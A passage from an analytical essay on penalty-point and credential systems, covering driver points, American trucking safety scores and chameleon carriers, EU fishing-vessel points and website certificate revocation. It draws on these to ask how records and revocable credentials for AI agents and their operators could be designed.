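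Points may also encourage drivers to leave the scene of a crash. In the model, the chance of detection is fixed, but a driver who has just hit something can still affect it. In the invented example, being identified costs a driver with nine points 720 dollars, including the fine, and a driver with a clean record 138 dollars, so the first has about five times as much reason to drive away. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño, citing SWOV, list hit-and-run crashes among the undesirable behaviours that points systems can encourage, again without a figure. The usual remedy is to punish leaving the scene more severely than the original offence, but this gives drivers no reason to stay if they expect to lose their licence either way and think they are unlikely to be found.

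### Obeying only some of the rules

Drivers can also avoid points without deceiving anybody, by obeying only the rules that are easy to obey. The best evidence comes from Italy, where Benedettini and Nicita studied how many tickets the national police issued each month, mainly in the two years before and the two years after points began. They controlled for the number of cameras and patrol cars, the weather, unemployment and the price of petrol.

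Benedettini and Nicita found that seat-belt offences fell by 68%, while the other offences they studied, such as speeding and drink-driving, changed little or not at all. Belt offences also kept falling, whereas the others began to rise again within a few months. They interpret this as the substitution effect described in the first section, in which drivers wear seat belts to save their points for speeding.

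This interpretation has two problems. Italy sharply raised the fine for not wearing a belt when it introduced points, so some of the 68% must be due to the fine. Wearing a belt also takes almost no effort, so one would expect belt use to respond most to any new penalty, even if no drivers were budgeting their points.

The findings on speeding also vary. An abstract for *Rational Drivers, Irrational Enforcers, and Road Safety* reports that points had only a weak and temporary effect on speeding in Italy. But Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño list a 2009 paper, also by Benedettini and Nicita, as finding a 73% fall in speeding tickets. The difference between belts and speeding may therefore depend a good deal on each study's method and period.

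In Benedettini and Nicita's data, each 1% fall in seat-belt offences went with 0.13% fewer deaths and injuries among people in vehicles, but 0.18% more among pedestrians. If this relationship held over the whole 68% fall, deaths and injuries would be about 14% lower among people in vehicles and about 23% higher among pedestrians than without the fall. Benedettini and Nicita attribute the increase among pedestrians partly to the Peltzman effect, named after the economist Sam Peltzman, who argued that drivers who feel safer take more risks.

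That estimate is probably too uncertain to rely on. Benedettini and Nicita note that earlier studies of seat belts disagree about whether the Peltzman effect exists, and they find that accidents in Italy fell by about 10% overall. If the Peltzman effect is real, a higher fine for driving without a belt would produce it too. Only the substitution effect is specific to points, and a government could reduce it by giving more points for offences that endanger others. This may have worked in Spain, where the most serious offences fell more than the mildest, as the previous section described.

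Drivers can choose where to break rules as well as which rules to break. Someone who knows where a camera is can brake in front of it and speed up afterwards, so detection is almost certain for a few metres and very unlikely for the rest of the journey. At the Bundestag hearing, Schäler asked for wider use of section control, in which two cameras measure a car's average speed over a stretch of road. This makes braking just for the cameras ineffective, though drivers can still speed on roads without cameras. The risk of getting points can also vary with local policing. Castillo-Manzano and Castro-Nuño give the example of bad parking that brings a fine and points in a large city, but only a fine in a small town that lacks the staff to run the system properly.

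### Plea bargains and courses

Even when the police stop the right driver, the points may never reach the record. In many American states a prosecutor can let someone accused of speeding plead guilty to an offence that carries no points, such as driving with defective equipment. The court avoids a trial and still collects a fine, and the driver keeps a clean record, which may be why the practice is hard to stop. Federal rules prohibit states from hiding convictions in this way for holders of commercial licences, such as lorry drivers.

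Plea bargains also make the record less useful for finding dangerous drivers. Somebody who has pleaded down three speeding offences looks as safe on it as somebody who has never committed one. Whether a driver's speeding offences show on the record may depend on whether the driver could afford a lawyer.

Courses can have a similar effect, although their purpose is to improve driving. In France a driver can recover up to four points by attending a two-day course, at most once a year. Someone who commits four one-point speeding offences a year and takes the course every year can continue indefinitely without coming close to losing the licence. The yearly limit stops worse offenders from recovering all the points they lose.

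Italy's system was even more forgiving when Benedettini and Nicita described it. Drivers started with 20 points and could lose no more than 15 at once, however many offences the police found. A driver who reached zero had 30 days to attend a course and pass a written and a practical test, and could keep driving in the meantime. The licence was suspended only if the driver failed or didn't turn up. A competent but reckless driver could presumably pass, so the penalty for reaching zero was the time and expense of the course and tests. Letting such drivers keep their licences might be reasonable if they had learned to drive more safely, but a test shows only that they can drive safely while an examiner is watching.

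### Who the points can reach

Points discipline people only for acts that the authorities can trace to them. Identifying the vehicle, account or company is not enough if somebody else can choose whose record the points go on. An operator that runs many AI agents through one account would be much like a fleet owner. If the points went to individual agents, the operator could assign them to an agent it was about to retire. Putting the points on the operator's own record would prevent this, as long as the operator could not escape that record. Drivers cannot easily escape theirs because they have only one legal identity, but companies can restart under a new name and online sellers can abandon an account and open another.

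## Points for companies: American trucking and European fishing

Trucking firms commit violations through their drivers and fishing companies through their crews, much as an AI operator would through its agents. American regulators score trucking firms in great detail, but a firm with a bad record has often been able to get a new registration number and start again. The European Union's points for fishing vessels are much cruder, but they stay with the vessel when the owner sells it.

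### How the American system scores a trucking firm

The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA) regulates companies that run trucks and buses across state lines, which it calls carriers. Each carrier has a USDOT number, under which the agency records the carrier's inspections, violations and crashes. The largest carriers have more than 50,000 vehicles, but 80% of all carriers have six or fewer.

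FMCSA's *Safety Measurement System (SMS) Methodology* (2026) explains how the agency scores carriers in seven categories, such as unsafe driving, working hours and vehicle maintenance. Each violation that an inspector records at the roadside gets a severity weight from 1 to 10, based on how strongly that kind of violation is associated with crashes and how bad those crashes tend to be. In most categories, the agency adds 2 if the violation was serious enough to take the driver or vehicle off the road immediately. One inspection can add at most 30 to a category. The agency then multiplies the result by 3 if the violation is less than six months old, by 2 if it is between six months and a year old, and by 1 if it is between one and two years old. Older violations don't count.

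The agency then adjusts the total for exposure. For unsafe driving and crashes, it divides by fleet size, with an allowance for vehicles that cover many miles. For the other categories, it divides by the number of relevant inspections, weighting recent ones more heavily, so a clean inspection improves the score.

A hypothetical carrier had 8 long-distance lorries eighteen months ago and 10 six months ago, and has 12 today, an average of 10. The fleet covers 1.2 million miles a year, or 120,000 per lorry based on that average. The formula for this type of lorry converts that mileage into a multiplier of 1.3, so the carrier's exposure is 10 × 1.3 = 13. Inspectors have recorded one unsafe-driving violation at each of three inspections.

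| Violation | Severity | Weighted total today | Weighted total five months later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speeding, 2 months ago | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Improper lane change, 9 months ago | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| No seat belt, 20 months ago | 7 | 7 | 0 |
| Total | | 47 | 25 |
| Total divided by exposure | | 3.6 | 1.9 |

The agency compares the carrier's score of 3.6 with the scores of carriers that have similar vehicles and between three and eight inspections that found unsafe driving, then assigns a percentile from 0 to 100, where 100 is the worst. Ordinary freight carriers get an alert at 65 in this category. The threshold is 60 for carriers of hazardous materials and 50 for bus companies, because their crashes tend to do more harm. If our carrier commits no further violations, its score roughly halves in five months. It will then have no percentile, because the agency ranks a carrier on unsafe driving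 only if at least three inspections in two years found such driving.

Because the ranking is relative, a carrier, unlike a driver with penalty points, can't work out how many more violations would put it over the threshold. If every carrier halved its violations, the percentiles would stay the same and just as many carriers would get alerts.

An alert may bring a warning letter, more roadside inspections or an investigation. According to FMCSA's *Revised Carrier Safety Measurement System* (2023), the law requires a review of any carrier that is among the highest-risk for four months in a row. A carrier loses its right to operate only if an investigation finds serious enough problems, or if the agency orders it off the road for another reason, such as an unpaid fine. Because an alert alone doesn't stop a carrier from operating, using rough data is easier to justify. Unlike a French driver's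 record, an American carrier's score includes violations for which the police never issued a ticket. If a court dismisses a ticket, the carrier can have the violation removed. If the driver is convicted of a different charge, perhaps after one of the plea bargains described in the previous section, the violation's severity falls to 1.

The exposure adjustment has its own weakness because carriers mostly report their own mileage. A long-distance carrier that overstates its mileage can raise its multiplier from 1 to 1.6 and cut its score by more than a third. For firms with smaller lorries, the multiplier can reach 3, which cuts the score by two thirds. The multiplier drops back to 1 above 200,000 miles per vehicle, presumably because the agency no longer believes the figure. Investigators can also correct the mileage, but they visit only a small share of carriers.

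### How well the scores predict crashes

To test the system, FMCSA calculated scores from old data, then looked at each carrier's crashes over the following 18 months. Carriers with an alert in at least one category had a 79% higher crash rate than active carriers with none. Six of the seven categories identified carriers with above-average crash rates. Outside evaluations were slightly less favourable. The University of Michigan found a strong relationship with crashes in five of the seven categories, and the American Transportation Research Institute, the industry's research body, found that carriers with alerts crashed more often in four of the five it examined.

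These results show that the scores help to find dangerous carriers, but not that scoring carriers makes them drive more safely. That is harder to test because the agency scores every carrier for which it has enough data.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, was more critical. GAO's *Federal Motor Carrier Safety* (2014) argued that most carriers have too few inspections to compare reliably, and that many carriers the agency labelled high-risk had no later crashes. GAO still favoured using data to choose which carriers to investigate, but wanted the agency to revise its method.

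The difficulty is worst for small firms. The National Academies' *Improving Motor Carrier Safety Measurement* (2017) explains that predicting each carrier's crashes isn't feasible, partly because crashes are rare. Suppose a safe firm averages one crash a year for every 20 lorries and a dangerous firm averages two. If each runs three lorries for two years, the safe firm has a 74% chance of no crashes and the dangerous one a 55% chance, so a clean record gives the agency little evidence that a firm is safe. This is why the system also uses violations, which are more common. Even so, only about 200,000 of 550,000 active carriers had enough data for a percentile, according to the National Academies.

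The National Academies considered the system reasonable but recommended trying item response theory, a statistical method from school testing. The method estimates a pupil's ability from answers to questions of varying difficulty, and would similarly estimate a carrier's underlying attitude to safety from its violations. The agency tried this but, as the trade magazine Heavy Duty Trucking reported, left it out of the changes it proposed in 2023.

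Those changes are simpler. FMCSA (2024) lists seven, including simplified severity weights, more emphasis on recent violations and a replacement for the fixed comparison groups. Under the current method, a carrier's ninth inspection with a violation moves it from the group with three to eight such inspections to the group with nine to 21. Its ranking may then improve only because the other carriers in the new group are worse. FMCSA considers whether a safety issue exists more important than how many ways an inspector documented it, so it will also sort more than 2,000 violation codes into about 100 groups. A carrier will then no longer do worse because an inspector recorded the same problem under several codes.

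The agency approved the new method in November 2024, but its June 2026 methodology still describes the old one, with severity weights from 1 to 10 and the old comparison groups. So twelve years after GAO's criticism, the system had changed mainly in its list of violations. Freight carriers' scores have not been public since 2015, when Congress had them taken off the agency's website, so customers can't use them to choose a safer firm.

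### Chameleon carriers

Scoring is useful only if the record stays with the firm. In August 2008 a bus crashed in Sherman, Texas, killing 17 passengers. FMCSA had ordered the operator off the road two months earlier, but the operator had kept running under a new identity. Such firms are known as chameleon carriers. At the time, a banned firm could reapply online with its old name, address and telephone number, and the agency had no process for detecting this.

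Some firms made little effort to disguise themselves. GAO (2009) identified 20 bus companies that were probably reincarnations of banned ones. One banned company in California had been shut down for not paying a fine of about $5,000. Its successor's shop still had the old company's brochures and business cards on the counter.

Nobody knows how many chameleons there are, because the regulator would have to investigate tens of thousands of new applicants a year and then prove its case against the suspects, according to GAO's *Motor Carrier Safety* (2012). GAO instead compared the registration details of new applicants, such as names, addresses, telephone numbers and company officers, with those of carriers registered since 1974. It counted an applicant as a suspect if enough details matched those of an older carrier and that carrier had a motive to disappear, such as a severe crash, a fine,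 a ban or a bankruptcy.

The number of suspects rose from 759 in 2005 to 1,136 in 2010, mostly because there were more applicants. The suspects' share of applicants rose only from 1.5% to 1.7%. About 94% of the suspects were freight carriers.

These are only suspected chameleons. A new firm may have bought an old firm's lorries, or an owner may have reorganised a business after a divorce. GAO compared older carriers with and without a motive, and found that those with a motive were about twice as likely to match a new applicant. If innocent matches are equally common in both groups, roughly half of the suspects were innocent. Matching is therefore accurate enough for deciding whom to investigate, but far too inaccurate for refusing registrations automatically.

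GAO also found that 18% of the suspects later had a severe crash, meaning one with a death or injury, compared with 6% of other new applicants. Crashes involving the suspects killed 217 people over six years. Chameleons are probably more dangerous than other new firms, but perhaps not three times as dangerous, because GAO didn't exclude firms that never began operating or soon stopped, which had little or no chance to crash. If a third of the other applicants never operated, for example, the rate among the rest would be 9%. The suspects may also have had larger fleets.

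The agency later took only 7% of the suspected firms off the road for safety violations, compared with 11% of the others. This may be because people who have run a trucking firm before know better how to get through an audit.

### Why it was so easy to start again

A new application for operating authority cost 300 dollars in 2012. The fine for evading the regulations was between 200 and 500 dollars for a first violation, so a chameleon carrier that got caught might pay less than it had paid to apply. In the formula from the first section, extra points can't reduce a licence's value by more than the cost of getting a new one, because a holder facing a larger loss would replace the licence. GAO warned that raising the fines for ordinary violations could backfire by giving more firms a reason to disappear.

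The law also made chameleons hard to prosecute. After a decision in 2010, the agency no longer knew whether federal or state law applied when it had to prove that two firms were the same, so it gathered evidence for both. In its southern region, cases that had taken three to six weeks now took six to twelve months. State laws differed widely. In Texas a new firm wasn't responsible for the old one's liabilities unless it clearly accepted them. In New York the agency could have trouble if the two firms had ever operated at the same time. In Florida the same people had to be involved in both, so an owner could register the new firm in a spouse's name. Officials suspected that some carriers chose their state because of these differences.

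It was much easier to stop a chameleon before it registered, because the burden was then on the applicant to satisfy the agency. After the Sherman crash, FMCSA began to check every application from bus companies, and later from household movers. By May 2011 it had checked 5,777 applications and rejected 1,408, though not all of these were chameleons. Another 594 withdrew, and 527 of the movers applied instead as freight carriers, which the agency didn't check. Officials believed some switched to avoid scrutiny. GAO estimated that two or three more specialists would have been enough to check the suspicious freight carriers as well.

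Inspectors sometimes found chameleons by accident, for example by noticing another firm's number under a fresh coat of paint.

### The registration reforms of 2025 and 2026

FMCSA agreed with GAO and tested automated screening of applicants, described in its *Implementation of Methodology to Identify Chameleon Carriers*. It planned to extend the checks to freight carriers along with a new registration system, but that system took many years to arrive.

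Chameleon carriers were still a serious problem in February 2026, when a lorry crash in Indiana killed four people. According to press reports cited in *Congresswoman Hageman Introduces SAFE Act to Combat Chameleon Carriers* (2026), the lorry belonged to a network of carriers with several identities and a combined 1,552 violations and 91 crashes. Such a network can look like a group of small firms with unremarkable records because its violations and crashes are spread over several USDOT numbers. Private companies had meanwhile begun to match carriers' details themselves. FreightWaves' *FMCSA Delivers on 30-Year Promise With Motus Registration System* describes a free tool from the freight marketplace DAT that shows whether a banned carrier has used the same address or telephone number.

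The new system, Motus, opened in May 2026. The Department of Transportation promised that Motus would end "the days of cycling registration numbers". New applicants must pass an identity check with document scans and facial recognition, and so must about 800,000 existing registrants when they first log in (Cannon, 2026, *FMCSA readies launch of new motor carrier registration system*). This should stop people from registering under invented names, but an owner can still ask a spouse or an employee to register, because the check doesn't establish who runs the firm.

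It is too early to tell whether Motus has reduced the number of chameleons, and its launch has had problems. Heavy Duty Trucking's *FMCSA Pauses Biennial-Update Enforcement Amid Motus Transition* (2026) reported in September that the agency had stopped penalising carriers for missing two-yearly updates due on or after 1 June while it stabilised the system. Those updates include the mileage the agency uses to adjust for exposure.

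Congress is also considering several bills. The SAFE Act would require the agency to study chameleon carriers and build an automated tool to detect their applications, 14 years after GAO demonstrated one (Transport Topics, *Senators introduce SAFE Act to target chameleon carriers*). The REVOKE Act would let the transportation secretary inactivate certain USDOT numbers immediately (FleetOwner, *REVOKE Act targets chameleon carriers through tighter DOT registration rules*, 2026). Faster revocation would get dangerous firms off the road sooner, but it would do little to stop them from returning under another number.

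### Points that stay with the fishing vessel

Under the European Union's 2009 regulation on fisheries control, a fishing licence belongs to a particular vessel, and the licence holder gets points when the crew commits a serious infringement. The detailed rules of 2011 set 3 points for failing to record or report catches properly, 4 for using prohibited gear, 5 for landing undersized fish, 6 for fishing in a closed area, and 7 for fishing without a valid licence or obstructing an inspector. One inspection can add at most 12 points, which isn't enough to suspend a licence that had no points.

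| Total points | Consequence |
|---|---|
| 18 | Suspension for at least 2 months |
| 36 | Suspension for at least 4 months |
| 54 | Suspension for at least 8 months |
| 72 | Suspension for at least 1 year |
| 90 | Permanent withdrawal |

The points stay on the licence after a suspension, unlike in Bourgeon and Picard's model of a driving licence, where they are erased. If a vessel returns with 18 points, those count towards the next threshold of 36. But all the points are deleted if the licence holder goes three years without another serious infringement. The holder can also get 2 points removed in a few ways, such as volunteering for research into more selective fishing gear.

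Like a driver's total, and unlike the American score, a vessel's total isn't adjusted for exposure.

If the owner sells the vessel, the new licence holder inherits the points. The seller must give any potential buyer a certified statement of how many there are. The buyer can then demand a lower price, so the seller pays for the bad record even when leaving the business. Suppose a trawler earns 50,000 euros a month and has 12 points, and 6 more would bring a two-month suspension. If the buyer expects a 50% chance of a 6-point infringement before the points are deleted, the expected loss is 50,000 euros, and the buyer should offer that much less than for a vessel without points.

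An owner could scrap the vessel and build another, but this is expensive. An EU country may add a vessel to its fleet only if it removes at least as much fishing capacity, so a replacement needs capacity that somebody else has given up. Each vessel keeps the same number in the EU fleet register even when it moves to another member state, so repainting it does not give it a new identity.

Some gaps remain. Someone who sells a trawler with 17 points and buys a clean one has a clean licence again, though the swap costs money. A company with three trawlers can have 17 points on each without a suspension, much like the fleet owner in the previous section. If a vessel leaves the EU fleet, its points no longer matter. The regulation partly deals with the people involved by requiring member states to run a separate points system for masters, the vessels' captains.

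### Uneven enforcement and the 2023 reform

The bigger problem has been that countries applied the rules unequally. In a 2017 special report on fisheries controls, based on visits to Spain, France, Italy and the United Kingdom, the European Court of Auditors found that the four countries used points to very different extents, and that practice varied even within a single country. There was also no European register of infringements and penalties, which made it hard to check whether vessels were treated the same for the same infringement.

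One reason is that only serious infringements brought points, and the 2009 rules let each country decide which were serious, taking into account things like the infringement's value and the damage it caused. Another reason is that the country whose flag the vessel flies assigns the points, even if another country's inspectors caught it. Being strict would put that country's fleet at a disadvantage against competitors fishing the same stocks, so its government has a reason to be lenient.

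Ireland did not have a lasting points scheme for licence holders until 2020. Fishing companies challenged the rules in court, and opponents objected that licence holders could get points without a criminal conviction. In May 2018 the lower house of parliament annulled the government's regulations.

The EU adopted a reform in November 2023, and most of its new rules on penalties have applied since January 2026. It lists infringements that every country must treat as serious, sets common criteria for judging whether others are serious, and introduces minimum fines for serious infringements. Its measures to improve detection may matter more than these changes to penalties. They extend electronic tracking and catch reporting to smaller vessels and, from 2028, require cameras on larger vessels with a high risk of breaking the rules on discarding fish. The reform addresses the main reasons for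 uneven enforcement, except that each country still punishes its own fleet.

There is little evidence on whether the points have reduced illegal fishing. Countries applied them so unevenly that even a careful before-and-after comparison would reflect each country's enforcement more than the effect of the points.

### What a record has to be attached to

Holders can't shed a record attached to something they need and can't cheaply replace. A record attached to a USDOT number is easy to shed, because a firm can apply for another number and keep the same trucks, drivers and customers. One attached to a fishing vessel is fairly hard to shed, since the owner can't fish without a vessel and a new one costs a great deal.

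American regulators could in principle attach records to lorries, which also have permanent identification numbers. States already use these numbers together with the USDOT number to stop banned carriers from registering vehicles. But lorries are easier to replace than trawlers, and no rule limits their number. A carrier could sell or lease out lorries with bad records and lease others. Dangerous driving also depends more on who runs the firm than on which lorry the driver uses, so a second-hand lorry with good brakes doesn't become more dangerous if its previous owner made drivers work too long.

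The fishing system has the same weakness, because a vessel's record may be a poor guide to how its new owner will behave. Passing on the points is useful mainly because it stops the old owner from escaping the penalty. To identify dangerous operators, regulators also need to find out who is really in charge and keep a record of those people.

AI operators are closer to trucking firms in this respect. They can open accounts and create agents cheaply, and they may not own any equipment that is hard to replace. An operator could drop a record attached to an agent's name even more easily than a trucking firm can drop a USDOT number. Attaching the record to the operator's verified owners would make it harder to drop, although someone else could still register on their behalf, as in Florida.

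## Withdrawing a digital credential: website certificates

Withdrawing a licence achieves little if the people who rely on it don't find out. A police officer can look up a driver's licence at the roadside, but a shop dealing with an AI agent would need to know within a fraction of a second whether the agent's credential is still valid. Browsers have the same problem whenever they open a website, because websites identify themselves with certificates that can be revoked. Website certificates are the largest working system of revocable digital credentials, and revocation has always been the weakest part of that system.

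### How a browser checks a certificate

A certificate is a signed statement that a particular public key belongs to a particular website, such as a bank's. The bank keeps the matching private key secret and uses it to prove that its site is the one named in the certificate. Without this proof, somebody who controlled a café's wireless network could send customers to a copy of the bank's site and collect their passwords. The certificate shows only that the browser has reached the right address, not that the bank is honest.

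Organisations called certificate authorities issue the certificates. Before signing one, the issuer usually asks applicants to prove that they control the website, for instance by placing a file with agreed contents on it. *An End-to-End Measurement of Certificate Revocation in the Web's PKI* (Liu, Tome and colleagues, 2015) describes how a browser should then check the certificate. The website sends its certificate to the browser, usually with a second one that certifies the issuer. The browser follows the signatures back to an issuer on a list of trusted ones that came with the browser or the operating system. It then checks that each certificate is within its dates and that nobody has revoked it.

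An issuer may revoke a certificate because someone stole the private key, the issuer made a mistake or the holder misused the certificate. The *Latest Baseline Requirements* of the CA/Browser Forum, where issuers and browser makers agree on common rules, give issuers 24 hours to revoke a certificate if the key was stolen and five days if there is evidence of misuse. The rules don't allow suspension and include nothing like penalty points.

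Revocation also does little to punish the holder. Any issuer can certify any website, so a site that loses its certificate can apply to a different issuer the same day. Revocation is meant to protect visitors from a certificate that has become unreliable, rather than to change how the holder behaves.

### Lists and live queries

The oldest way to announce revocations is a published list. The issuer signs a file with the serial numbers of all the certificates it has revoked, and the browser downloads the file and checks whether the website's certificate is on it. These files can be large. Liu and colleagues found that the list for a typical certificate was 51 kilobytes, and the largest, which belonged to Apple, was 76 megabytes. A browser that checked properly would have to download the list before showing the page. It could keep a copy, but the copy would miss any revocations made after the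 download.

With a live status query, the browser instead requests the status of a single certificate from the issuer. The answer is tiny and usually arrives within a quarter of a second. However, every query reveals to the issuer which website somebody at a particular internet address is visiting.

Browser makers also had to decide what to do when the certificate's issuer doesn't answer a query about whether it is still valid. If the browser refuses to open the page, a fault at the issuer makes thousands of working websites unreachable, and users will probably blame the browser. Most browsers therefore treated the certificate as valid. This defeats the purpose of the check, because an attacker who can intercept a visitor's connection to a website can usually block the query to the issuer too.

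A method called stapling avoids some of these problems. The website regularly fetches a signed status answer from the issuer and sends it with the certificate, so the browser doesn't have to contact the issuer. However, an attacker with a stolen key can leave the answer out unless the certificate includes an instruction for browsers to require it. Few website owners asked for such certificates. *Ending OCSP Support in 2025*, from the non-profit issuer Let's Encrypt, says that only "a very small percentage" of its subscribers did.

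Google took another approach in 2013 and began sending Chrome a list of revoked certificates in the background. This adds no delay when a page loads and reveals nothing about the user, but Google capped the list at 250 kilobytes, so it had to leave most revocations out.

### What browsers did in 2015

Liu and colleagues measured how well certificate revocation worked. They used 74 scans of the whole internet between October 2013 and March 2015 to find about 5 million valid website certificates, and checked every day whether issuers had revoked them. They also built 244 test cases and ran them on 30 combinations of browser and operating system.

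More than 8% of unexpired certificates had been revoked. Most of these revocations followed Heartbleed, a software flaw discovered in April 2014 that could expose a website's private key. Before Heartbleed, just over 1% of unexpired certificates had been revoked. Earlier research cited in the paper found that after a month, only about 13% of the site owners who should have revoked their certificates had done so.

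By default, no browser both made all the necessary checks and rejected certificates whose status it couldn't establish. Internet Explorer came closest. Firefox ignored the published lists, and Chrome made most of its checks only for the more expensive certificates that require closer verification of the applicant's identity. Phone browsers made no checks. Only about 3% of certificates were used solely on servers that supported stapling.

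Chrome's own list contained 41,105 of the 11.5 million revoked certificates that the researchers found, or about 0.35%. This figure overstates the problem, because Google deliberately left out revocations made for administrative reasons. But the list also missed many that mattered. Only 41 of 392 revoked certificates belonging to the thousand most popular websites ever appeared on it.

The paper describes a deadlock behind these figures. Website owners saw little point in revoking certificates because browsers rarely checked for revocation, and browser makers saw little point in checking because owners rarely revoked. A licence for AI agents could reach the same deadlock if shops and banks don't check it, because the authority would then have little reason to keep the records up to date.

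### Letting credentials expire

The industry has since largely given up on live queries. Let's Encrypt switched off its query service on 6 August 2025 and now publishes only lists of revoked certificates. Aas (2025), in *OCSP Service Has Reached End of Life*, gives privacy as the main reason, since an issuer could keep records of people's browsing by accident or under a court order. The service was also a burden to run, with about 340 billion queries a month at its peak. Lists have meanwhile become more practical. Since 2025, Firefox has used CRLite, a compressed format that fits nearly all revocations on the user's device.

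The main substitute for revocation is a shorter lifetime. If a certificate is valid for only a few days, the issuer doesn't need to announce that it should no longer be trusted. The issuer can refuse to renew it, and every browser will reject it once it expires. The browser checks the expiry date against its own clock without contacting anyone, so an attacker can't block the check.

In April 2025, members of the CA/Browser Forum voted to shorten the maximum lifetime of website certificates, which was then 398 days. It fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 in March 2027 and 47 in March 2029. The forum's *Ballot SC081v3* (2025) argues that status services are unreliable because several parties have to act before a revocation has any effect, whereas expiry dates are "incredibly reliable". Apple proposed the change, and all four browser makers supported it. Of the 30 issuers that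 took part, 25 voted in favour and five abstained.

Some certificates already have much shorter lifetimes. McPherrin (2026) announced in *6-day and IP Address Certificates are Generally Available* that anybody can now get a 160-hour certificate from Let's Encrypt. The forum's rules don't require issuers to revoke certificates this short-lived. Let's Encrypt has no plans to make them the default, because many websites haven't fully automated their renewals, but it is cutting its standard lifetime from 90 days to 45.

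The drawback of short lifetimes is that credentials must be renewed more often. A website needs two certificates a year at 200 days, about 8 at 47 days and about 55 at 160 hours. TWCA, one of the issuers that abstained, called the step from 100 days to 47 too drastic and warned that sites unable to automate renewal might go back to unencrypted connections, in a statement reproduced in Helme's *Shorter certificates are coming*. This may happen to a few neglected sites, but the schedule gives owners four years to prepare, and AI agents would presumably have automatic renewal from the start.

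A more serious problem is that agents can't keep working without the issuer. If they hold one-hour credentials and renew them halfway through, an outage longer than half an hour will cause credentials to start expiring, stopping agents that have done nothing wrong.

Refusing renewal works as a sanction only if the issuer also checks the holder's record first. Issuers of website certificates mostly check that the applicant still controls the website, so a fraudster who controls a site can keep renewing its certificate indefinitely. Issuers of agent licences could also check the holder's penalty points at each renewal, but the sanction would work only if other issuers refused the holder too.

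### How much an agent can do before anyone notices

A one-day delay in learning of a revocation matters little for most websites, because an attacker with a stolen key still has to intercept visitors one network at a time, but it matters more for an agent that acts quickly. Suppose an agent places one order a second, and shops check its credential against a list that the issuer updates once a day. If the issuer revokes the credential just after publishing the list, the agent can place up to 86,400 more orders before the shops find out. If revocations come at random times of day, the average is 43,200.

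The table shows the same calculation for other arrangements. The ten-day row is based on the longest time the forum's rules let a browser rely on a stored answer to a status query.

| How shops find out | Longest delay | Orders after revocation |
|---|---|---|
| Live status, updated within a minute | 1 minute | 60 |
| One-hour credential expires | 1 hour | 3,600 |
| List refreshed daily | 1 day | 86,400 |
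| 160-hour credential expires | 6.7 days | 576,000 |
| Stored status answer runs out | 10 days | 864,000 |
| 47-day credential expires | 47 days | 4,060,800 |

A revocation list updated daily can stop an agent sooner than a credential that expires after six days, but only at shops that check the list. The expiry date stops the agent everywhere. Combining the two makes sense, because the short lifetime limits how long an agent can keep using a revoked credential at shops that don't check.

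These figures count only the time after the issuer has revoked the credential. Before that, somebody has to notice and report the violation, and the issuer has to investigate. If agents' issuers had the five days that website issuers get in cases of misuse, the agent could place another 432,000 orders in that time. A shop could prevent many of these orders by limiting how many it accepts from one agent in an hour, which doesn't depend on revocation.

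### Sanctions against the issuers

Issuers can also lose their trusted status. The companies that make browsers and operating systems, mainly Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft, each keep their own list of trusted issuers and decide which to remove. If a browser removes an issuer, people who visit websites that use its certificates see a full-page warning, so no site owner will want certificates from that issuer.

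Symantec was the largest issuer to lose trust in this way. In 2015 Google discovered that a Symantec subsidiary had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Symantec said they were internal tests and dismissed the employees responsible, but outsiders kept finding improper certificates in public logs. In March 2017 Google's engineers concluded that Symantec had failed to supervise partners that had issued at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called this exaggerated and misleading, and said that only 127 certificates were improper. After months of public argument, Google settled on a plan to reject Symantec's older certificates from April 2018 and the rest from October 2018. In the meantime, Symantec sold its certificate business to a competitor, DigiCert.

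The case against Entrust rested on a long series of smaller failures. *Entrust in Trouble* (Ristić, 2024) traces the company's persistent problems with Mozilla and other browser makers back to 2020. Issuers have to publish a report on each incident, so anyone could see how Entrust explained its mistakes and whether it kept its promises to improve. On 27 June 2024, Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024) announced that Chrome would stop trusting new Entrust certificates because of six years of compliance failures and unmet commitments. DigiCert, which was by then hoping to win Entrust's customers, reports that Apple and Mozilla followed with cut-off dates in the same month as Google's.

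Entrust's chief executive replied that the events had "no security implications", in a statement reproduced in Red Sift's *Google will no longer trust Entrust certificates from October 2024*. That may be true of each incident alone, but Google based its decision on the whole record. The sanction resembles penalty points in that many minor violations add up to a serious one, but Google published no scale or threshold. Its test is whether an issuer's value to Chrome users exceeds the risk of keeping it, so Entrust couldn't have worked out how many more incidents would make Google stop trusting it. Google also runs its own issuer, so it was judging a competitor, though others could check its reasons against the published incident reports.

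Cutting off a large issuer is slow because its customers have done nothing wrong. Google estimated that Symantec had issued over 30% of the web's valid certificates in 2015. Rejecting them all overnight would have broken a large part of the web, and people would have switched to a browser that still opened their bank's website. In October 2018, 19 months after Google's first proposal, Mozilla postponed its final step because more than 1% of the million most popular sites still hadn't replaced their Symantec certificates. But browsers stopped trusting the Dutch issuer DigiNotar within days in 2011, after hackers used it to create a false certificate for Google. They could act faster because the breach was much worse and because DigiNotar was small enough to remove quickly.

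Google reduced the disruption by rejecting only Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024. Chrome continued to accept older ones until they expired, so the last could have worked until December 2025, more than 17 months after the announcement. With 47-day certificates, the same phase-out would end within seven weeks of the cut-off date. Chrome takes each certificate's date from public logs, so Entrust could not get round the rule by backdating certificates, as the Chinese issuer WoSign had done to evade an earlier deadline.

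Entrust lost less than the browsers' withdrawal of trust may suggest. It kept its customers for a time by selling them certificates that another company issued, and in 2025 it sold the business to a third issuer, Sectigo. This arrangement differs somewhat from what chameleon carriers do, because a company that browsers still trusted now had to check the certificate applications.

Large issuers are also reluctant to revoke their own customers' certificates. In March 2020 Let's Encrypt found a software error that had affected about 3 million certificates and said it would revoke them all. It revoked 1.7 million by the deadline and left most of the others in place, because revoking them would have stopped too many websites from working. The CA/Browser Forum now requires issuers to have a plan for mass revocations and test it every year. An authority that licensed AI agents would face similar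 pressure if hospitals or payment systems depended on one large operator. Its threat to withdraw that operator's licence would be believable only if customers could switch to another operator quickly.

### Credentials for AI agents

Governments and industry groups have several plans for issuing credentials to agents, and the technical drafts borrow heavily from website certificates. *X.509 Certificate Profile for Autonomous AI Agent Identity* (Sharif, 2026) proposes certificates that name the agent's owner and list what the agent may do. The draft comes from a small security company and has no formal standing at the IETF, the body that develops internet standards. It recommends that certificates last 1 to 24 hours for agents that perform a single task and up to a year for permanent agents.

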